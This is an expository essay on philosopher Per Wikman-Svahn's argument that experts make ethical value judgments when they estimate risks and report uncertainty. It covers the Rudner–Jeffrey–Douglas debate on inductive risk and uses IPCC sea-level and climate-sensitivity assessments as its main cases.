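# Per Wikman-Svahn on value judgments in risk assessment and uncertainty analysis

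## Wikman-Svahn's work and the debate over values in science

Per Wikman-Svahn is a philosopher of risk at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. He argues that experts make ethical and social judgments when they estimate a risk and describe its uncertainty, before anyone decides what to do about it. Philosophers of science have debated this idea since the late 1940s, and Wikman-Svahn takes the core of his argument from a six-page article published in 1953. He contributes mainly by applying the argument, above all to sea-level rise and climate models.

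Wikman-Svahn came to the subject through radiation protection, the field that sets limits on people's exposure to ionising radiation. His doctoral thesis at KTH, *Ethical Aspects of Radiation Risk Management* (2012), collects five articles. In one, a review of radiation protection around nuclear power, he identified four central ethical problems, among them the influence of value judgments on scientific risk assessments. In another he examined a proposal that regulators should ignore very small doses, however many people receive them. Small risks add up, so a one-in-a-million chance of death for each of ten million people means ten expected deaths. He would allow such exclusions only case by case, and only where the expected harm is small. The thesis also includes a response to the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, which several writers had called a "black swan", an event beyond anyone's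 expectations. He and Niklas Möller replied that evidence of the earthquake and tsunami hazard already existed, and they proposed the name "black elephant" for a disaster that people ignore in spite of such evidence.

By 2013 Wikman-Svahn was a scientist at the Swedish Defence Research Agency and a postdoctoral scholar at Pennsylvania State University, where he worked in an earth-science institute and an ethics institute. He is now a researcher at KTH, and his profile there, *Per Wikman Svahn*, lists his themes as robust decision making (choosing a policy that performs acceptably across many possible futures), worst-case scenarios, adaptation to sea-level rise, radiation risk and values in climate models.

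Four of Wikman-Svahn's writings directly concern value judgments in science. The earliest is *Why Philosophy-of-Science Is Important When Assessing the Outlook for the Ice Sheets*, a set of slides from a 2013 talk to scientists who study ice sheets. KTH's list of his publications, *Publikationer av Per Wikman Svahn*, includes the other three. One is a book chapter, "The flow of values in environmental risk assessments" (2021). The other two are 2022 papers he wrote with climate scientists and others, "The value of values in climate science" and "How do value-judgements enter model-based assessments of climate sensitivity?"

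### The terms

A value judgment is an evaluation of something as good, bad, better or worse, and it may guide a choice that evidence and logic leave open. For example, if two equations fit the same measurements equally well, a researcher may choose the simpler one because she values simplicity. In his talk, Wikman-Svahn lists simplicity, coherence, explanatory power and fruitfulness as common values in science. Philosophers call these epistemic values, from the Greek word for knowledge, because people value them for the sake of knowledge. Non-epistemic values are moral, social or political, such as public health or fairness.

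The value-free ideal is the view that non-epistemic values should play no part in judging whether the evidence supports a scientific claim. Despite its name, the ideal permits epistemic values in that judgment. It also permits non-epistemic values outside that judgment, as Elliott and Richards explain in *An Introduction to Values and Science*, the opening chapter of a handbook on the subject. For example, a researcher may study cancer because she wants to save lives, and a government may consult its citizens' values before it builds a nuclear power plant.

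Some philosophers deny that anyone can draw a sharp line between epistemic and non-epistemic values. Coherence with established theory usually counts as epistemic, but it leads away from the truth when the theory is false. Epistemic values also conflict with each other, and social preferences may influence how much accuracy someone gives up for simplicity. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), finds these objections largely persuasive but keeps the distinction as a reminder of which goals a value mainly serves in a given context. That seems enough for the present argument, because protecting people from a poison and describing accurately how it works are different aims, even if some values serve both.

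In regulation, risk assessment is the expert estimate of what harm may occur and how probable it is, and risk management is the decision about what to do given that estimate. According to Vareman and Persson (2010), in *Why separate risk assessors and risk managers*, the separation of the two tasks has long been central to risk analysis. Critics have complained for just as long that assessors make their own value judgments within the assessment, where the people affected have no access to them. The separation is supposed to keep facts apart from values, so it depends on something very like the value-free ideal.

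### Rudner's argument

The debate concerns the role of values in deciding how much evidence is enough to accept a claim, which looks like a purely scientific matter. Nobody in the debate disputes that values influence science from outside. For example, funders choose which diseases to study, and ethical rules forbid some experiments on human beings, however much scientists might learn from them.

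The article from which Wikman-Svahn takes his argument, Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), opens by setting the outside influences aside. Writers who denied that science was neutral had pointed out that choosing a research problem involves values, and that scientists are human beings with likes and dislikes. Their opponents had easy answers. The choice of problem comes before the research, and personal bias is a fault that a good scientist tries to correct. Rudner wanted an argument that reached the scientific method itself. Wikman-Svahn's slides lay it out in four premises, which run roughly as follows:

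1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. The decision to accept or reject a hypothesis therefore depends on whether the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how serious a mistake would be, in an ethical sense.

If all four hold, scientists make value judgments in doing science, and a scientist who tried to avoid them could never accept anything.

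In Rudner's example, a tester should want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people. A tester checking a sample from a lot of machine-stamped belt buckles needs much less evidence to accept that the lot is sound. (Wikman-Svahn's version uses pencils instead of buckles.) Both testers may use the same statistics and be equally careful, but a mistake about the drug would have worse consequences. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had demanded for the hypothesis that a test would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

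Philosophers have tried to avoid this conclusion. Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses because they can report probabilities instead. Wikman-Svahn gives most of his attention to this reply, which needs its own discussion. Isaac Levi granted that scientists accept hypotheses but held that only scientific values, such as simplicity and explanatory scope, should set the standard for doing so. His position is quite plausible for a cosmologist but harder to defend for the drug tester, who knows that patients will take the pills if she accepts the hypothesis.

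### How high should the bar be?

Neither Rudner nor Wikman-Svahn's slides give a formula for "strong enough". Modern decision theory supplies a simple one, and the following is a gloss on their argument in those terms. Let *p* be the probability that a hypothesis is true. Let *a* be the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *b* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting the hypothesis then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *a*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × *b*. Accepting is the cheaper option when

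(1 − *p*) × *a* < *p* × *b*, which rearranges to *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If releasing a lethal batch of the drug would be 99 times as bad as throwing away a good one (*a* = 99 and *b* = 1), the tester should accept the hypothesis that the drug is safe only if its probability exceeds 99%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be for pencils, the threshold drops to 50%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*.

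The evidence bears on *p* but not on *a* and *b*, which come from whoever judges how bad each error would be. *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) likewise states that loss functions, the general form of *a* and *b*, depend on the particular analyst's moral values and goals as well as her knowledge. Its example is a metal detector, for which a missed gun is far worse than a false alarm.

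A real test usually produces a score rather than *p* itself, so someone has to choose a cutoff. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, work through a diagnostic test on which healthy people score 0 on average and sick people score 2, with the same spread in both groups. A cutoff of 1 catches 84% of the sick and wrongly flags 16% of the healthy. Raising the cutoff to 2.5 reduces false alarms to about 1% of the healthy but catches only 31% of the sick. No cutoff eliminates both kinds of error, because the two groups' scores overlap.

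Kaivanto and Steel point out something the informal debate had mostly missed, that the right cutoff also depends on the base rate, or how common the disease is. If one person in a hundred has the disease, then at a cutoff of 1 only about 5% of the people who test positive are sick. So how harmful each kind of error would be is not enough to determine a standard of evidence. The 5% level of statistical significance limits how often a test will report an effect when there is none. Nobody should read it as a demand for 95% certainty that a reported effect is real, because that probability also depends on the base rate.

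### Douglas's extension

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel gave the problem its usual name, inductive risk, in 1965. Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Hempel thought that values could never count as evidence for a hypothesis, but that no one could write a sensible rule for accepting hypotheses without first deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

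Douglas accepted both points. Hempel had looked only at the final step, where a scientist accepts or rejects a theory, but Douglas argued that scientists run the same risk when they choose a method, record their data and interpret the results. Her cases come from studies in which toxicologists fed dioxins, a group of highly toxic chemicals, to laboratory rats.

The choice of a significance level is closest to Rudner's own case. A stricter level produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, which makes dioxins look safer than they are and leads to too little regulation. A laxer level has the opposite effect and imposes unnecessary regulatory costs on industry. Testing more rats would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of just 200 rats cost about 3 million dollars at the time.

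Value judgments are more surprising in the recording of data, which is probably Douglas's best example. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study that became central to the regulation of dioxins. Pathologists have read its slides of female rat livers at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and at the request of the paper industry in 1990. They counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists of 1990 could not agree on how to classify what they saw, so they settled it by majority vote. Their lower estimate of the risk then led Maine to relax its rules.

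Pathologists will miss some cancers if they call every borderline case harmless, and report some that are not there if they call every one malignant. Hiding the doses from them would normally help, since any leaning would then affect all the groups alike. It could not work fully here because the livers at the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning that could reveal the dose, and most of the borderline cases were in those groups.

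Toxicologists also disagreed over how to interpret the results, in particular whether dioxin has a threshold, a dose below which it causes no cancer. At the lowest dose the rats had no significant excess of tumours, which might mean that the dose was harmless. But with 50 rats in each group, the study could not have detected a 1% rise in cancer, which would affect many people in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a threshold set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than those that did not, such as the United States.

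These cases also help Douglas answer an objection from Ernan McMullin, who held that the people who apply science should weigh the consequences of error and that scientists need not. A regulator who receives a table of tumour counts doesn't know that some slides were borderline, so only the pathologist can consider the consequences of misclassifying them.

Rudner argued that accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgment whether or not the scientist notices it, whereas Douglas argues that scientists have a duty to consider the foreseeable consequences of their errors. But she adds that the consequences hardly matter where there is almost no chance of error, and that in some research, such as work on the coherence of atom beams, it is difficult to imagine a mistake that would harm anyone. She also holds that scientists may use values to decide how much evidence to demand, but may not substitute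 values for evidence by believing something because they would like it to be true.

Most philosophers who write on the subject now side with Douglas against the value-free ideal, though Elliott and Richards list a good number trying to save some form of it. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) offer one of the more thorough recent criticisms of her argument in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable*. They argue that everyone already agrees scientific knowledge is fallible, and that fallibility alone is no reason to bring in social values. A significance test shows only whether a pattern in the data is likely to be real. Researchers accept a larger claim, such as that smoking causes cancer, after many different checks have eliminated the alternatives. They add that people disagree about social values in ways that evidence cannot settle, so thresholds based on those values would make scientific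 agreement harder to reach.

This defence is strong for science that can wait for all those checks, but weaker for a risk assessment, which regulators usually need sooner. Uygun Tunç and Tunç accept that a narrower version of the argument, confined to cases with foreseeable practical consequences, may be a problem for the value-free ideal in scientific advice to policymakers. Wikman-Svahn's work concerns this kind of advice.

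## Why reporting uncertainty does not remove value judgments

The most serious reply to Rudner is that scientists can report only probabilities and leave the decision, and the value judgments it requires, to those who have to act, such as doctors or regulators. Wikman-Svahn's 2013 talk is mainly an answer to this reply.

### Probabilities instead of verdicts

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued from the example of a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample make it probable, to some degree, that the whole batch is free of active virus. Jeffrey thought there was no answer to whether this is probable enough to accept the hypothesis, because the hypothesis doesn't specify what the vaccine is for. The same probability could be high enough for a vet to give the vaccine to pet monkeys but too low for a doctor to give it to children.

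To use invented numbers, suppose the tester puts the probability that the batch is safe at 98%. The vet thinks using a bad batch would be nine times as bad as wasting a good one, so by the threshold formula he needs 90%. The doctor thinks it would be 999 times as bad, so she needs 99.9%. If the tester accepts the hypothesis, she gives the doctor the wrong advice, and if she rejects it, she gives the vet the wrong advice. If she reports 98% instead, both can decide correctly. Jeffrey adds that always using the strictest standard would not help, since it would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. The problem is worse for a law of nature, because people use it in countless decisions where the harm from an error differs.

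Jeffrey therefore turned Rudner's argument around. If accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, he concluded, then accepting hypotheses is not a scientist's job.

Jeffrey acknowledged that his view requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and that it would be hard to put into practice even with one. He also acknowledged that it looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached. He admitted that these difficulties might be fatal to his own view, but he did not think they could save Rudner's.

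### Hedging until no serious doubt remains

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, defends the ideal without relying on numerical probabilities. He agrees that scientists run inductive risks if they must give plain answers to questions such as whether dioxins cause cancer. But he argues that they can hedge by weakening their claims until the evidence fully supports them. In Douglas's dioxin case, toxicologists could use a range of tumour counts instead of choosing one reading of the slides. They could also run the calculation with and without a safe threshold, vary the significance level, and publish all the results. If they know too little for that, they can say that an outcome is possible, what would follow from a stated assumption, or, in the extreme case, that they have no idea.

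Douglas had anticipated this response. She argued that a statement of uncertainty can itself be inaccurate, so somebody still has to judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz accepts this for some hedged statements but denies it for others. His benchmark is the facts that everyone relies on without question, such as that plutonium is toxic or that Africa is larger than Australia. These could be wrong in principle, but no sensible official worries that they are. He argues that advisers should hedge their claims until they are as secure as these facts.

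Betz's example of good practice is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Its guidance note for authors distinguishes six levels of understanding, from a poorly known process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a type of statement for each. On Betz's reading, experts who can't agree on a range should give an order of magnitude instead. His concern is also political, because he thinks legitimate institutions should set collective goals in a democracy, rather than a handful of experts.

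In a 2015 reply to Betz, Stephen John pointed out that the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt", which Betz uses for his standard, comes from criminal law, where jurors reasonably return a plain verdict of guilty even though some doubt always remains. So people can meet the standard without hedging every claim, but they must decide which doubts are too small to matter, and it is hard to see how they could do that without considering what is at stake. Elabbar, in *Varying evidential standards as a matter of justice*, cites John among several critics who argue that the risk of error carries over into the hedging, and that heavily hedged claims are of little use to policymakers without expertise. Katie Steele, another of these critics, argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) that advisers have to make value judgments for deep-seated pragmatic reasons.

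Betz seems right about extreme cases such as "It is possible that dioxins cause cancer at low doses," which is about as safe as an empirical claim can be. But safe claims are easy to produce, and an adviser can always make more of them than anyone will read.

### Choosing among true statements

Wikman-Svahn builds his answer on this abundance. In his 2013 talk he concedes that scientists might in theory provide statements at every level of confidence. They often can't in practice, because money, time, space and readers' attention are limited. Spelled out, his argument runs roughly as follows:

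1. Experts can make many different statements about an uncertain quantity, all of which the evidence supports.
2. Practical limits force them to publish only some of these.
3. Their selection affects what readers do, and some selections will lead to worse mistakes than others.
4. The evidence alone does not determine which statements to publish.
5. Experts therefore have to consider the consequences of error when they choose.

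Wikman-Svahn's concern is that readers may act badly because they have been given some truths and not others. This can happen even if every published statement is true, whereas Rudner's argument relies on the risk that someone testing a hypothesis will accept a false one. Betz's strategy protects against false claims, so it does not prevent the harm Wikman-Svahn describes.

Betz grants that scientists may lack the resources to identify every uncertainty and make it explicit, but he regards this as a practical obstacle and thinks they can still try to approach the ideal. This is a fair defence of many ideals, but it works less well here, because the ideal doesn't help an adviser with room for ten statements choose which ten to include. Adding an eleventh would bring her closer to completeness but make the other ten harder to notice.

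Betz also points out that a scientist facing an arbitrary choice could roll a die, which would not obviously commit her to any moral view. An adviser could choose which statements to make in the same way. But Betz accepts that it would be wrong to leave a choice with serious moral consequences to chance, and he calls Douglas's argument conclusive for anyone who grants that scientists have to make such choices. An adviser appears to face such a choice when she decides which statements to make.

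### Three sea-level cases

Wikman-Svahn takes his examples from the IPCC's projections of sea-level rise. In 2013 the IPCC projected a rise of 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100 if emissions stayed very high. It called this the "likely" range, which in IPCC usage means that it has at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. There could therefore be up to a 34% chance that the true value lies outside it.

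Wikman-Svahn tentatively suggests other statements they could have made. They could have expressed high confidence that the rise would be less than 80 metres, or called it virtually certain to be less than 10 metres. They could also have said, with medium confidence, that it was "very likely" to be less than 2 metres, which he compares with a 2012 report from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The 80-metre statement is almost sure to be true but useless. The designer of a coastal power station might need the 2-metre statement, even though it is more likely to be wrong. *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* defends trading some precision for more confidence, or the reverse, in IPCC findings. The IPCC's vocabulary leaves a further choice, because "likely" covers 66% to 100% and "very likely" covers 90% to 100%, so an outcome with a probability of 95%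 fits both terms.

The IPCC gave no probability for any particular sea level above its range because it judged the evidence too weak, and Clark and colleagues (2015) still thought so two years later. Newer projections relied on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' opinions, and Clark and colleagues had low confidence in them. But the IPCC did warn, in a table note reproduced by the website GreenFacts, that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise sea level substantially above the range, though probably by no more than several tenths of a metre this century.

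Someone had to decide how reliable an estimate must be before it is worth publishing, even though it would be unfair to read the resulting 2013 range as a political choice in disguise. Rudner's question about when evidence is "strong enough" applies to that decision, where the alternative is to publish no estimate.

The 2007 report is a clearer example of scientists withholding an estimate. Its model-based projections of sea-level rise by the end of the century ran from 18 to 59 centimetres, but they left out possible changes in how fast the ice sheets flow into the sea. The report stated openly that it gave neither a best estimate nor an upper bound. Carbon Commentary's *The 2007 IPCC synthesis report* (2007) attributes this to poor understanding of what controls the flow of Greenland's ice. A London School of Economics blog post argues that the scientists would have helped policymakers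 far more by using their expert judgment to estimate the missing part. Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, cites the defence that the scientists had reached no consensus on the size of the effect, which some suspected could add as much as one or two metres.

Wikman-Svahn comments that saying nothing is also a value judgment, because decision-makers may misread partial or hedged statements. A planner might easily take 59 centimetres as a ceiling, since it was the largest number given. His slides give no evidence that planners did so, and such evidence would strengthen his point.

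Elabbar uses a distinction from the philosopher Torsten Wilholt to explain more precisely what is at stake when experts withhold judgment. They make fewer errors of both kinds, but they also produce fewer findings. The aim of finding the truth does not determine the right balance, because it requires both findings and reliability. In 1990, for example, the IPCC declined to say whether human activity had caused the observed warming, and it expected that reliable detection would probably take a decade or more. Waiting made a mistake less likely but left governments without an expert judgment in the meantime.

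Wikman-Svahn's remaining case concerns the choice of methods. Process-based models calculate sea-level rise from the physics of oceans and ice. Semi-empirical models take the relationship between temperature and sea level from past records and project it forward. Yale Climate Connections' *IPCC's New Estimates for Increased Sea Level Rise* (2013) reports that semi-empirical models tend to give higher figures. The IPCC noted that many of their projections were up to about twice as high as those from process-based models, but gave them low confidence because scientists did not agree that they were reliable.

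This is the weakest of the three cases as it stands. Doubting a method because experts disagree about it looks like an ordinary epistemic judgment, and the IPCC did tell its readers about the higher figures. The only value judgment is the further decision not to let a disputed method widen the main range. If the method turns out to be right, leaving it out would lead people to build too low.

### What a town with a sea wall needs to know

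A simple example shows how a true statement can fail its reader. A town has a sea wall that can cope with a rise of 0.98 metres, the top of the likely range. Making the wall higher would cost 1 (in, say, millions of dollars), and a flood would cost 20. Assume that the higher wall would certainly prevent the flood and that the lower one fails if the sea rises past 0.98 metres. If *p* is the chance of that happening, leaving the wall alone has an expected cost of 20 × *p*. Building is cheaper when

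20 × *p* > 1, or *p* > 5%.

The town's engineer looks up the likely range and learns that *p* is at most 34%, which is consistent with both 2% and 20%. At 2%, the expected loss from flooding is 0.4, and she should leave the wall alone. At 20%, it is 4, and she should build.

The owner of a car park behind an identical wall would lose only 2 in a flood, so he should build if *p* exceeds 50%. He knows that it doesn't, so he can decide from the likely range alone. In this example, the range is enough for the person with little to lose but not for the one with a lot to lose. An author who knows who the readers are can foresee this, even if nobody intended it.

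A small change of convention would settle whether the engineer should build a higher wall. In a 2019 report on the ocean, the IPCC defined a likely range as running from the 17th to the 83rd percentile, which leaves a 17% chance of a rise above the top of that range. That is well over 5%, so she should build. But to decide how much higher the new wall should be, she needs to know about the part of the distribution outside the likely range.

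### Could experts publish the whole distribution?

The obvious remedy is to publish the entire probability curve. The engineer, the car-park owner and everyone else could then read off the number they need, and the experts would not have to choose which numbers to report. Putting a data file online costs almost nothing, so limited space no longer seems a good reason to leave the curve out. The IPCC moved partly in this direction in its 2021 report, which gave "very likely" as well as "likely" ranges for sea level and showed separately the processes that models cannot yet represent with confidence.

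More detailed reporting would have helped the engineer, but it would not remove the judgment, because somebody has to decide what the curve looks like. Rudner made this point three years before Jeffrey's article. A scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability *p* has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is *p*, and she may be wrong about that too.

Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they should accept other hypotheses. His idea seems to be that a scientist simply has a degree of belief and reports it. Parker and Winsberg (2017), in *Values and evidence*, grant that this would work for an ideal reasoner who always has an exact degree of belief. But actual scientists are often unsure what probability their evidence supports.

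The IPCC's 2013 sea-level range, for example, covers the middle 90% of the model projections, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The IPCC gave the range a probability of at least 66%, rather than 90%, because the models might be wrong in ways that the spread of their results did not reveal. If the projections are taken at face value, the chance of a rise above 0.98 metres is 5%, exactly the engineer's threshold. The IPCC's adjustment changed that to "at most 34%". The adjustment was probably wise, but it was an expert judgment, and other experts might have made a larger or smaller adjustment.

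Steel (2015), in *Acceptance, values, and probability*, develops Rudner's point for Bayesian analysis, in which a scientist starts with a prior (the probability she gives a hypothesis before seeing the new evidence) and updates it using likelihoods (how probable that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true). Steel argues that scientists accept or reject these inputs much as they accept or reject hypotheses. As Parker and Winsberg explain his view, people seldom have precise degrees of belief to use in the calculation, so they represent them with a convenient distribution, such as the bell-shaped normal distribution. If inductive risk applies to that choice, values can affect the resulting probabilities as well as the decision about how much probability is enough to accept a hypothesis.

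The choice of shape can greatly change the estimated probability of extreme rises. A normal distribution and a Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard alternative with fatter tails, can both centre on 0.75 metres and put exactly 66% of the probability between 0.52 and 0.98 metres. The normal curve gives a 3.1% chance of a rise above 1.2 metres, and the *t* curve gives 5.7%. A town with a 1.2-metre wall and the same costs as before should leave the wall alone if it uses the normal curve, but build if it uses the *t* curve. These curves are illustrative rather than published projections, but an expert who knew only the likely range could not tell which was better.

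Parker and Winsberg argue that the priorities of model builders also influence probability estimates, regardless of anyone's attitude to error. When forecasters estimate the probability that a river will flood, they can't take account of everything they know about it, so they use a simulation model in place of part of that knowledge. Its builders simplified some things more than others, depending on what they cared about. For example, they may have represented the vegetation crudely because they wanted accurate river levels. With other priorities, they would have built a somewhat different model and got somewhat different probabilities from the same background knowledge. Forecasters often have no feasible way to correct for this.

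This doesn't prove that moral or social values must settle every such choice. An expert might choose the normal curve because it is simple, which is an epistemic reason, or she might publish both curves. Publishing both is often best, but many other curves would also fit, and she must decide which ones are plausible enough to include. Elliott and Richards likewise observe that experts who describe a wide range of outcomes or decline to make a prediction still have to decide what range to describe and when to withhold judgment.

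### Is selection only a matter of communication?

A defender of the value-free ideal could accept nearly all of Wikman-Svahn's argument and still hold the ideal. Choosing which well-supported claims to put in a summary differs from judging whether the evidence supports them, and Elliott and Richards note that the ideal allows values to guide how scientists communicate their findings. On this view, the IPCC's authors made value judgments only in deciding what to communicate.

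Wikman-Svahn answers that the same argument applies to the journal papers on which an assessment rests. The researchers who wrote them also chose their methods and models, decided how to express uncertainty, and left things out. If he is right, communication and inference are hard to separate, because each group of scientists reasons from what earlier groups chose to report. Selection in the journals would therefore affect which conclusions an assessment can support.

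The mechanism is plausible, but the talk does little to show that it operates. The slides contain a diagram of science flowing into assessments and policy, with questions about methods, uncertainty and omissions beside it, but they do not analyse any journal papers. The sea-level cases don't show it either, because researchers had published the higher semi-empirical projections and the assessment gave them low confidence. Douglas's rat liver example is better evidence that judgments made early in research are invisible later. But a pathologist who classifies a slide may get it wrong, which is the kind of risk Rudner described. The example does not show that researchers face the problem of selecting among true statements.

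The pressure to select is probably weaker in journals, too, because researchers can attach their data and code, and most readers are specialists who know what a paper leaves out. The duty to consider consequences, as Douglas defines it, covers only those a scientist can foresee, and consequences are harder to foresee for a paper on the physics of ice than for a report to governments.

Wikman-Svahn's selection argument therefore succeeds for expert advice, where space is usually limited and readers usually have a lot at stake. It is weaker against the value-free ideal as a rule for judging evidence. Extending it to the underlying research would require showing, for a particular estimate, where the researchers could reasonably have made different choices and how much the result would have changed.

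## Value judgments in estimates of climate sensitivity

Wikman-Svahn later helped to look for value judgments in estimates of climate sensitivity, the long-run rise in the Earth's surface temperature after a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The higher it is, the more countries must cut emissions to stay below a given temperature. *How do value-judgements enter model-based assessments of climate sensitivity?* (Undorf, Pulkkinen et al., 2022) examines the choices that scientists make when they estimate it from climate models. The paper's conclusions are the joint work of four authors. Wikman-Svahn contributed to the investigation, methodology and editing, while Sabine Undorf, a climate scientist, and Karoliina Pulkkinen, a philosopher, wrote the first draft.

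### One range, several meanings

In 1979 a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated climate sensitivity at near 3 °C, with probable bounds of 1.5 and 4.5 °C that it called informed guesses at best. The IPCC gave the same bounds in 2013 as a "likely" range, without a best estimate. It judged a value below 1 °C extremely unlikely and one above 6 °C very unlikely. In 2021 it narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C.

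As with sea level, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "very unlikely" as at most 10%. The 2013 report called a climate sensitivity above 6 °C "very unlikely", which therefore allowed up to a 10% chance of it.

It would be tempting to compare the reports and ask which values led their authors to present the range differently. Undorf and colleagues decided against this because the methods, the evidence and the social context had all changed in the meantime. They divided the work behind any one model-based assessment into five steps instead:

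1. Scientists choose the question, such as whether to estimate one global figure or a measure that shows regional differences.
2. They build models. A group that improves its simulation of desert dust helps the Caribbean, while one that works on soot helps countries under the Indian monsoon.
3. They derive a climate sensitivity from each model.
4. They combine the models, often by giving each the same weight.
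5. They publish and communicate the result.

They took 13 examples of choices, labelled A to M, from the published literature. For each, they noted who makes the choice, how it might affect the estimate, and which epistemic and non-epistemic values are relevant. They count a value as relevant if it may guide the choice or if the options have different implications for something people value. The second condition is easy to meet because it doesn't require anyone to have considered the value.

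### Four of the choices

Modellers can't simulate every cloud, so they use simplified equations and tune the uncertain parameters until the model reasonably matches the observed climate. Climate sensitivity is normally a by-product of this process. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI-ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, describe an exception at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. After correcting some programming errors, the modellers there found that their model's sensitivity had doubled to about 7 °C. Low tropical clouds, which reflect sunlight, were disappearing quickly as the simulated climate warmed. The modellers set a target of about 3 °C and discussed rejecting anything above 4 °C. They removed most of the increase by making the air in shallow clouds mix more strongly with its surroundings, and after further adjustments the final version had a sensitivity of about 2.8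 °C.

Mauritsen and Roeckner say they lowered their model's sensitivity to match recorded warming. The previous model had already warmed more than the real world did in the twentieth century, and one with twice its sensitivity would have done worse. A modeller could accept this scientific reasoning without considering who would suffer from an error. Undorf and colleagues ask whether tuning favours one use of a model over others, and so some stakeholders over others, which is a fair but less direct question.

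The choice still affects anyone who later relies on the models. In a hypothetical set of ten equally weighted models, replacing one sensitivity of 2.8 °C with 7 °C raises the average by 0.42 °C. If many groups discard their most sensitive models, the remaining ones may make high sensitivities look less probable than they are. Mauritsen and Roeckner think this may have happened and offer their own case as anecdotal evidence, but they can't say how common it is.

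Scientists also have to choose how to measure a model's sensitivity. Running a modern model until its deep ocean finishes warming takes too much computing time for routine use. The standard method is to quadruple the carbon dioxide abruptly and run the model for 150 years. As the simulated planet warms, the gap between the energy it absorbs and the energy it emits shrinks. Researchers plot this gap against the warming, extend a straight line to the point where the gap would close, and halve the warming at that point to estimate the effect of one doubling. This estimate is generally lower than the sensitivity found by running a model to equilibrium.

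Undorf and colleagues ask whether this choice reflects a view that the next 100 to 200 years matter more than the distant future, possibly because scientists give priority to the generations who will live then. But cost and convention seem enough to explain it. A panel of experts set the standard experiment after consulting other scientists, and a group that ignored it would get results that were hard to compare with the rest. The measure may be more useful to people in the next century than to those a thousand years from now, but this doesn't show that anyone gave them priority.

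The third choice is closer to Rudner's argument. The Earth's temperature varies even without outside influence, which makes it harder to tell how much of the recorded warming greenhouse gases have caused. Scientists usually use models to estimate the size of these natural swings, and the estimates may be wrong. Undorf and colleagues cite a paper led by the climate scientist Katarzyna Tokarska that doubles the estimate to be safe. Tokarska, Hegerl and colleagues (2020) took the same precaution in a related paper, *Observational constraints on the effective climate sensitivity from the historical period*, where they repeated their analysis with twice the variance and got wider uncertainty bounds. If natural variability were the only source of uncertainty, doubling the variance would widen the range by about 41%, because the width is proportional to the square root of the variance.

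A factor of two appears to be a convention rather than a measurement. Someone who worries most that too narrow a range will leave governments unprepared for a high value has reason to choose a larger factor, while someone who worries that a very wide range is useless has reason to choose a smaller one. This is the best of the four examples because the choice is part of the inference and the two errors have different social consequences. Even so, a cautious statistician might double the variance purely for the sake of accuracy.

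The fourth choice is whether to report the tails, the improbable values at either end of the distribution. Leaving them out may hide a serious danger, but stressing them may make scientists look alarmist and lose the public's trust. The climate scientist Rowan Sutton argued in 2018 that even calling an outcome "very unlikely" encourages policymakers to ignore it. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage IPCC authors to describe the tails, because an improbable outcome can still be a large risk if its effects are severe. They also warn that authors can frame a finding to avoid either false positives or false negatives, and that each framing emphasises different information, but they don't say which to prefer.

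Better data may not resolve the uncertainty in time. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports a test with simulated observations of temperature and ocean heat. If the true climate sensitivity is low, scientists may be able to determine it by the end of this century. If it is high, another 80 years of observations would not be enough to estimate it efficiently. The upper tail is therefore likely to stay uncertain longest if sensitivity is high, which is when it matters most. As with sea-level rise, authors have to decide what to tell people who need to act before the uncertainty is resolved.

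### Where values have most influence

Undorf and colleagues conclude that value judgments are relevant at every step, but that non-epistemic values probably have most influence when scientists choose the question and when they communicate the answer. Between those steps, scientists can seldom foresee the social effects of their choices. A programmer who chose a numerical method decades ago could not have known how it would affect today's estimate of warming, or who would gain or lose as a result. Many such decisions carry over from earlier versions of a model to later ones.

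This conclusion is plausible, but it challenges the value-free ideal less than the study suggests. The ideal already allows values in the first and last steps of research, so a case against it has to come from the middle steps, where the study finds that non-epistemic values have the least influence. The study does point to choices there, such as how to weight the models. It also argues that scientists rightly give very high or very low estimates extra scrutiny, because a mistake about them would have large social consequences. For example, when Stephen Schwartz published a very low estimate in 2007, other scientists soon found flaws in his method. This is a clear case of inductive risk, though a surprising result would attract scrutiny in any field. The study also warns that if outliers face tougher checks than expected results, later reviews of the literature will be biased towards the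 expected answer.

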